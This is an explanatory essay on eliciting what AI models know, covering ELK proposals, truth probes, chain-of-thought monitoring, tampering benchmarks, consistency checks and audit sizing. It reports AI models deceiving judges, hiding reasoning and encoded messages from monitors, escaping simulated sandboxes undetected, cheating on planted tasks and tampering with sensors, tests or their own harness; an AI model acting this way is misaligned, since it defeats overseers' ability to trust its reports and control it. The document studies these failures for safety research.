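|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% or less | 6% |

Christiano and colleagues put the simulator's figure for both at 0.5%. If the person treats tampering and defence as independent, the figure is about 0.25%. Either is far below 6%, which identifies the human simulator. Developers could penalise such negative correlations without knowing how X works. They would only need to notice that, when X is present, the diamond appears safe much more often than people expect.

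A human simulator could learn to hide the pattern by adding the opposite correlation to its answers. It would need to know whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will appear safe. Running the full predictor many times to find out would be slow. But a model only twice as large as the person's might reveal many of the person's mistakes, and it would use almost no computation compared with a predictor a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues admit that this argument is far from conclusive, and they think some other consistency check might still make honesty the easiest strategy.

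For developers who can't wait for a solution, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" recommends training many reporters with different data and penalties, and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that fails on unfamiliar cases will probably say what a person would say, so an alarm from even one reporter is worth taking seriously. This fails if developers train reporters to raise alarms or to disagree for the sake of variety.

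### What the 2022 prizes produced

At the start of 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for new training methods. A proposal could win without solving the whole problem if it worked against every known counterexample. The center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries, with 32 winning prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 others receiving $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The organisers had already considered most of the approaches, and they described a counterexample for each of the main families of proposals.

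| Proposal | How a dishonest reporter could pass |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | Use that state to choose at random among stories that fit the footage |
| Reward answers that help a second AI | Hide a code in answers that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon |
| Penalise large changes in the answers when the predictor's state changes only slightly | Exploit predictors in which a small change means a lot, such as adding "not" to a sentence |
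| Train a series of reporters for gradually better predictors | Answer honestly about the predictor's old way of modelling the world, and simulate a person when it adopts a new one |

The proposal about large changes shows why many of these ideas seemed promising. A robber might repeatedly try to put a screen in front of the camera, taking half as long each time. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. The direct translator gives almost the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The counterexample works because developers can measure small changes only in the predictor's internal state, and these need not match small changes in the world.

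The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes instead to ask only whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. Developers would collect cases where the diamond is known to be safe and explain how the predictor makes its forecasts in them, for example that light keeps reflecting from the same stable arrangement of atoms. In a new case, they would test whether this explanation still holds. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames, the footage looks the same only because the robber chose the copy well, so the normal explanation no longer holds.

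The developers would only need to detect that the usual explanation had failed, not understand the robber's trick. But ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, and thought there was a good chance that nobody could find explanations for the relevant behaviour of large models. A harmless new event might also make the usual explanation fail, so someone would still have to investigate.

### Probes for truth

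ARC's counterexamples show what could go wrong with a very capable model. Experiments on existing models have been more encouraging, partly because these models seem to represent many simple facts in a form that is easy to read.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes as the basis for that research group's own work on the problem. The method turns a question into two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no", and records the model's internal activity on each. It then fits a probe, a simple formula that converts this activity into a probability that the statement is true. The probe never sees the correct answers. Training only minimises:

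[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The difference in square brackets is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the other term penalises uncertainty. A probe that gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. One that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when prompts pushed the models towards wrong answers.

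In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that a probe can achieve a perfect loss under this formula by detecting any property that divides the questions into two groups, whether or not that property is truth. The probe can mark "yes" as true for one group and "no" for the other. When they added the word "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews, the probes often learned to detect the word. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tended to learn her opinion, which made them a kind of human simulator.

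Burns argued that a model probably contains only a few features that behave like truth, such as its own beliefs and people's beliefs, so a little extra evidence could identify the right one. The experiment with random words weakens this argument, though the researchers had made those words unusually prominent.

Supervised probes avoid some of this trouble because developers train them on correct answers. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI tested them on "quirky" models, trained to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name Bob and to answer correctly when it contained the name Alice. They trained the probes on the Alice prompts and tested them on the Bob prompts. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in performance between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when it was trained on easy questions and tested on harder ones.

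Probes worked best on the middle layers of the network, probably because the later layers represent the answer the model is about to give. In a separate test, a detector that looked for unusual internal activity, much as ARC had suggested, usually detected when a model was answering untruthfully. Given one truthful and one untruthful case chosen at random, it ranked them correctly about 95% of the time.

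Experiments with quirky models are good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while giving a false one. They are weaker evidence about the guarded diamond, because the researchers knew the right answers and the models had learned to be wrong only when they saw a particular name. ARC had said that, in the toy problems it suggested, there was little reason to expect a human simulator to be easier to learn than a direct translator, and the same is probably true of quirky models. Researchers have since built tests with tampered sensors, which are closer to the original problem.

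### Coherent answers and explained activations

In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues proposed a way to obtain training labels from a model without human answers. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Here yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ, and α is a positive weight. A set of labels scores well if the model can predict each one from the rest and the labels don't contradict one another. The developers then train the model on the labels it chose. On tests of mathematics, common misconceptions and helpfulness, this worked as well as training on correct labels and better than training on crowdworkers' labels. When guessing an author's gender from a piece of writing, people were right about 60% of the time and the trained model about 80%.

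The method can elicit only concepts that are already salient to the model. It did no better than chance when tested on an arbitrary, made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. Labels that follow a widespread mistake, such as reading a dolphin's grin as happiness, could also score well, because they are easy to predict from one another. The method's gains in mathematics are therefore a poor guide to how well it would work on questions about experience.

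Other researchers train a language model to answer questions about another model's internal activity, much like ARC's reporter. In late 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested such models, called activation oracles. They inserted recorded activity from one model into another and trained the second to answer questions about it in ordinary language. The oracles could reveal facts a model had learned in further training, such as a secret word it had been trained not to output. In four main tests, the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods that use a model's internals, and in three of the four they beat every other method in the comparison.

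An oracle can discover things that developers wouldn't have thought to build a probe for, but they still have to train it on questions whose answers they know. A model's internal activity contains a lot of information about the text it has just read, so an oracle may recover the text and guess the answer as a person would. If the model has read only calm reports about a patient, the oracle's answer that "the patient is comfortable" could be the model's conclusion or the oracle's own guess. To tell them apart, developers need cases where the model has evidence that contradicts the reports.

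### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is the easiest place to look for what a model knows, because a developer can read it. A vault AI might write in its chain of thought that it will put a photograph in front of the camera, but mention only that the diamond is visible in its final report.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a model may write out its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise, or only because it tends to. Necessity is the better protection, because a model that needs to write down a complicated plan for tampering will leave evidence of it and can't stop writing, as it could if it wrote only from habit. Using 13 evaluations in 24 environments, OpenAI found that longer written reasoning made models easier to monitor.

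This evidence is becoming less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

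*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

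In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can do. A monitor checked their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

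These results mean that a developer can conclude less about a hidden state when a model's reasoning doesn't mention it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has tampered with a camera, and a model that has tampered mentions it in its reasoning 80% of the time. If the reasoning doesn't mention tampering, the chance falls to about 2%. If a model that has tampered mentions it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%. In both cases, an open admission is still strong evidence of tampering.

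The causes are hard to avoid. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes, which OpenAI measures with simple instructions, such as to reason only in lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of the link with text prediction and asks leading developers to publish their own figures. Developers are unlikely to give up better text prediction, because it makes models generally more capable.

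If a model's written reasoning has become less informative, training may partly reverse this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its final output. The method needs no labels and no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool a particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models with this problem, including one whose training had taught it to hide things from a monitor, and all three became easier to monitor.

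Reasoning can predict an answer perfectly without revealing what the model knows about the world. If a model writes "the footage shows a diamond, so the owner will be satisfied" and then reports that the diamond is safe, the reasoning explains the report well but doesn't mention that the footage shows only a photograph of the diamond.

### When the model has no answer to give

The discussion so far assumes that the model has information about the hidden state and that the only difficulty is extracting it. The predictor has information about the photograph because it needs it to forecast the footage. Other hidden states may not affect anything a model has learned to predict, or may affect it only through intermediate causes that the model can track without determining the hidden state itself.

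A model that forecasts the heart rate and movements of patients who can't speak may contain a quantity that rises before they flinch and falls after they receive a painkiller. An honest report of this quantity would give a nurse better evidence about a patient's pain than a calm face would. But the quantity might track the feeling of pain, or only nerve activity that usually accompanies it. A reporter trained on the answers of patients who can speak could learn to report either one, and more accurate forecasts of heart rate wouldn't show which it had learned.

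The model may be uncertain about distant consequences. If it gives an unemployed person a 60% chance of being in work nine years after a course, an honest reporter can only report 60%. This is still useful, since a human simulator might give the confident answer that a career adviser would expect. But no method of questioning the model can reveal whether the person will be in work. ARC's proposal for long-term decisions, which it calls indirect normativity, leaves the final judgement to later people. It uses narrow elicitation, meaning answers to simple, unambiguous questions, to choose which people to trust.

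A translator can answer questions that rest on a false theory, as long as something real causes the effects that the theory tries to explain. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party because of a virus, the AI should tell these people that miasma was present, because the virus causes the pattern of illness that they attribute to miasma. If the guests fell ill because a poisoner chose them from a list, the AI should not say this.

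A model may be able to predict exactly what believers would say about the happiness of ghosts, but it has no further fact to report, so a human simulator's answer is the only one available. Nobody knows whether an AI system contains any information about its own feelings. A reporter could reveal an internal signal that steers the system away from certain tasks, as Berg and Kaiser's experiment did, but the system may contain no information about whether that signal feels like anything.

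## Testing whether the hidden state was learned

A direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers wherever the human judges are right, so a team can't tell from a high score on those cases which one it has trained. The team also needs cases where the judges are known to be wrong.

### Hiding a known truth from the judges

The easiest test, and the one to run first, uses facts the team already has. A hospital could film patients who can speak, record what they say about their pain, and show the judges only the silent video. The team would train the system on the judges' ratings and compare its answers with the patients' own reports. Researchers call this design sandwiching, and *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) traces it to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The debates about stories the judges couldn't read were tests of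 the same kind.

Overall accuracy can't be used to tell whether a system learned the hidden state or learned to copy the judges. Suppose the judges are right about 800 of 1,000 patients. A system that copies the judges perfectly is 80% accurate, but so is one that follows the patients' reports and makes random mistakes one time in five.

| System | Correct where judges were right (800 cases) | Correct where judges were wrong (200 cases) | Overall accuracy |
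|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the judges | 800 | 0 | 80% |
| Follows the patients' reports, with random mistakes | 640 | 160 | 80% |

Only the 200 cases that the judges got wrong distinguish the two systems, so the team should report those results separately. The experiments on quirky models similarly tested probes on prompts where the model had learned to answer wrongly.

A good result shows that the training method can overcome the judges' ignorance about patients who speak, but silent patients may differ from those patients in ways that matter. The withheld answers are also only self-reports, so a system could pass the test by learning who tends to complain.

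### Waiting for the truth to come out

For forecasts, a team can save the system's answers now and score them once the outcomes are known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) scored language models on 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 they generated from news articles. All the events happened after the models' training data ended.

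Using old questions would be quicker, but the answers may be in a model's training data, and developers don't always publish what that data contains. Even with new questions, a model whose training data ended earlier has a harder task, so a worse score doesn't necessarily mean that it is worse at forecasting.

Questions that resolve within months are also a poor sample of those that take nine years. Decisions affect which outcomes can be observed, too. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a court that jails a suspect. Nobody will find out whether that suspect would have committed a crime on bail. If the court followed an AI's advice, the AI could have classed hundreds of harmless people as dangerous without any of those mistakes appearing in its record. The team can recover part of the missing evidence by deciding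 some borderline cases at random, where that is acceptable.

Facts that emerge later can also test the human judges. In the RLHS study, shoppers rated a chatbot again after they learned what they had bought, and the new ratings revealed a failure that their first ratings had missed.

### Cases that fool every sensor

Random cases seldom include the situation a team most fears, so the team has to build cases that do. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) does this for measurement tampering, in which an AI interferes with several measurements to make a bad outcome look good.

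The simplest of their four datasets represents the guarded diamond with short Python programs. Each program starts with a list, the vault, that contains a diamond. Lines of code for a "protector" and a "robber" then change the vault, and the program takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the diamond is gone, but a rock just as hard has taken its place and the protector's code has replaced the other two measurements with fixed answers, so all three indicate a diamond. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, where the diamond is there.

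There are 5,000 trusted programs, which are simple enough that the measurements are always right. The other 20,000 are untrusted:

| Untrusted programs | Share | Is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| All three measurements positive, correctly | 40% | Yes |
| All three measurements positive, through tampering | 10% | No |
| All three measurements negative | 35% | No |
| Measurements disagree | 15% | Almost never |

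Roger and colleagues let a detection method use every measurement but never give it the truth about the untrusted programs. They then test it on randomly chosen pairs of one real and one fake positive, and record how often it ranks the real one higher (guessing would score 50%).

Another dataset contains stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may instead forge evidence that it did. An auditor in the stories looks at the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions. A third dataset contains programs that pass their tests but are wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers returns twice the first one, and the tests try only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The fourth is an artificial puzzle about edited text.

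The method that did best on most of the datasets uses cases of incomplete tampering, where only some of the measurements were falsified. For example, if one camera shows a diamond and another shows an empty pedestal, something has probably interfered with a camera. Roger and colleagues took a model trained to predict the measurements and trained a probe on its internal activity to distinguish trusted cases from cases where the measurements disagreed. They hoped the probe would also detect tampering that had falsified every measurement.

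This beat the simple methods on the diamonds, the stories and the text puzzle. On the stories, it still did far worse than a probe trained on the true answers, which was nearly perfect. On the faulty programs, no method beat the simplest ones. An honest mistake can make a program pass one test and fail another, so disagreement between tests is poor evidence of tampering there.

Those experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) have since reported competitive results on the benchmark with a different approach, which uses no measurements from the untrusted cases. They train several classifiers to agree on the trusted cases, then to disagree confidently on the new cases where they already differ most. One classifier might learn whether the diamond is there, and another whether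 the sensors indicate a diamond. A few trusted labels are then enough to choose between them.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports less encouraging results. Detectors of unusual internal activity worked well on some tasks, but none worked for every model and task.

Teams can also plant cases to test a finished agent. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents difficult tasks along with an opportunity to cheat. In one task, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken from what it shows, while a file elsewhere on the computer contains the coordinates. A judge who saw only the final answer would mistake cheating for excellent work. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

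Good behaviour on one kind of task poorly predicted behaviour on another. GPT-6 Sol never cheated on the software tasks but always cheated on the creative writing tasks. Agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested cheated at least as often as the rest. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not use the planted opportunities to cheat.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also points out that an evaluation may not be measuring what its makers think if models solve the tasks in ways nobody intended. Evaluators can check for this by reading some of the full runs as well as the scores.

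### Checking whether the answers fit together

When a team can't learn the true answers in time, it can still check whether a model's answers contradict each other. Fluri and colleagues do this by choosing questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then testing whether the model's answers are related in that way.

Suppose an AI adviser gives an unemployed person a 70% chance of finishing a course. It puts the chance of being in work nine years later at 60% for those who finish and 30% for those who drop out. The overall chance must then be:

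P(in work) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51

If the adviser gives 65% when asked directly for the overall chance, at least one of its four numbers is wrong. The team doesn't know which, but it has found an error nine years before the outcome.

Models have often failed such checks. In Fluri and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 seriously violated Bayes' rule in 59% of cases. Paleka and colleagues found that o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of the checks of whether the probabilities it gave to an event and its opposite added up to 1. They counted an error as a failure if it was at least as serious as giving 50% to one and 60% to the other.

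The checks can also be done without probabilities. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused a suspect bail but granted it when the researchers made the criminal record worse. The model trained on ETHICS failed in the same way when it scored winning $101,000 below winning $100,000. A reward model for pain should never give an episode a better score because it contains extra pain.

Some consistency checks predict accuracy much better than others. Paleka and colleagues measured how each forecaster's inconsistency correlated with its Brier score (lower is better). For a rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the rule about opposites, it was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where more consistent forecasters tended to be slightly less accurate. Better models tend to be both more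 consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the high correlations. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, when it will be possible to see whether consistency predicted accuracy over a longer period.

Satisfying the identity above is weak evidence that a model has learned the hidden state. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies it, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. A human simulator with a coherent picture of what people believe could satisfy it too.

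Training a model to pass consistency checks makes passing them even less informative. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one check, the forecasts did better on that check but did not reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks. A team that wants to use consistency as a test should not also reward the model for it during training.

### Dividing the budget between cheap and trusted labels

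Most of these tests need trusted labels, and so does training, so a team has to decide how many to buy. Mallen and Belrose studied this choice by setting a notional price of $1 for a trusted label and $0.10 for a cheap one. The cheap labels came from a small language model. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on cheap labels and then on trusted ones, and looked for the best mixture at each budget. These are the averages over three multiple-choice tasks, which the researchers had turned into yes-or-no questions:

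| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose describe how the best choice of labels depends on the budget. With very little money, a team can't buy enough trusted labels to teach the model anything, so it should buy only cheap ones. With a moderate budget, it should buy both, because cheap labels move the model in roughly the right direction until more of them add little, and trusted labels then improve it further. With plenty of money, it should buy only trusted labels. In a comparison over five tasks, cheap labels alone were best up to $64, a mixture was best at $256 and $512, and trusted labels alone were best from $1,024.

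Trusted labels can take up about half the budget even when they make up only 10% of the labels. With $257, for example, a team can buy about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 trusted ones, spending roughly half the money on each kind. When Mallen and Belrose used the trusted labels for the cases about which the partly trained model was least certain, accuracy at $257 rose from 77% to 79%. But this would miss cases where the model is confident and wrong, so some of the trusted labels should go to cases chosen at random.

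The amounts will differ for hidden states. The small model's labels were worse than the trusted ones, but nothing had been optimised to fool it. If the same photograph fools every judge that supplies cheap labels, more of those labels only repeat the mistake, and the ambiguity theorem shows that no number of them is guaranteed to settle what people value. The team also has to set aside trusted labels for testing before training starts, because a system can do well on its training cases and badly on others.

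### How many cases to audit

In an audit, the team picks cases at random from those the system really handles and pays to find out the truth about each. If failures occur in a fraction f of cases, the chance of finding at least one in n checks is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

A 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once requires at least 299 checks if the failure occurs in 1% of cases, 59 if it occurs in 5%, and 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1%. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate.

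At Mallen and Belrose's prices, 299 trusted labels would cost more than the whole $257 training budget. Even with no failures in 299 checks, the failure rate could still be just under 1%, or nearly 10,000 failures in a million cases.

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every failure they examine. If they recognise only 80%, the number of checks needed rises from 299 to 373. If the trick that fools the judges also fools the inspectors, no number of checks is enough.

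A team can save money by checking where failures are most likely. Suppose 1% of cases fail, and all of them are among the 10% that judges rated highest. Then one in ten of those highly rated cases is a failure, and 29 random checks among them have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The team can also check a smaller random sample of the remaining cases, in case some failures are there instead.

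### Why a clean audit expires

Suppose that one in every 1,000 plans an AI generates is a trick that fools the judge completely and looks better than any honest plan. If the team audits 299 random plans, there is a 74% chance that it finds no tricks. The developers then have the AI generate n plans and carry out the one that the judge would rate highest, as in the guarded vault. The chance that this plan is a trick is 1 − 0.999^n.

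| Plans to choose from | Chance that the chosen plan fools the judge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

Neither the judge nor the way the AI generates plans has changed. The audit measured how common tricks were among all plans, but selection picks the plans that look best, which are the tricks.

The outcome is less extreme if some honest plans earn the same top rating as the tricks. Suppose these make up one plan in 100. There are then ten of them for every trick, so with enough plans to choose from, about 9% of the chosen ones will be tricks. That is still around 90 times the rate in the audit.

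Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it makes highly rated behaviour more common. An audit of Li and colleagues' search agents before training would have found almost no use of the forbidden tool that the agents later relied on. Phan and colleagues cite earlier work in which stronger optimisation raised the measured reward while performance on the real goal fell. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela, a chess engine that plays far better than any person, by looking for positions that it evaluated differently after they rotated or mirrored the board, which should make no difference. A search algorithm found up to nine times as many of these failures as random sampling.

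The team should therefore audit what the optimised system does, and repeat the audit whenever training continues. This can also take fewer checks. When the AI picks from 1,000 plans, checking three chosen plans gives a 95% chance of finding a trick, while reaching the same chance with plans drawn at random before the selection takes 2,995 checks.

If developers use the audit results as a reward, however, training will also favour tricks that fool the auditors. Roger and colleagues didn't test their detectors against this kind of pressure, so their results apply better to audits done before such training than after it. Developers should keep at least one inspection method out of both training and the choice of which version to release.

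Agents that rewrite their own software make the problem worse. According to *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026), tampered parts of the harness (the software around the model) can pass from one version to the next and accumulate. The paper therefore looks for tampering in the successive changes to the harness's code.

### Which tests are possible

The tests a team can run depend on why the state is hidden. For some states, a team can only test indirectly, by examining a sign of the state or a similar case where someone knows more about the state.

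| Hidden state | Tests available | Can anyone check the state itself? |
|---|---|---|
| An event off camera or in an unread log | Withhold the log from the judges; plant cases that fool every sensor; audit at random | Yes |
| How strangers far away live | Withhold local inspectors' findings from the judges; audit at random | Yes |
| An old event that left no evidence | Withhold the truth about similar recent events; check consistency | Indirect tests only |
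| The results of a decision years from now | Score saved forecasts later; test shorter forecasts now; check consistency | Yes, but late |
| What would have happened under another decision | Assign the decision at random and compare groups | For groups; indirect tests only for one person |
| The feelings of someone who can speak | Withhold self-reports from the judges; check that extra pain never improves a score | Indirect tests only |
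| The feelings of a silent patient or an animal | Give painkillers; include healthy animals whose faces look pained; test on similar patients who can speak | Indirect tests only |
| The feelings of an AI system, if it has any | Reword the questions; compare its statements with its choices and internal signals | Indirect tests only, using indicators that nobody has validated |
| The happiness of ghosts | Check whether believers' answers are consistent | No, because there may be nothing to check |
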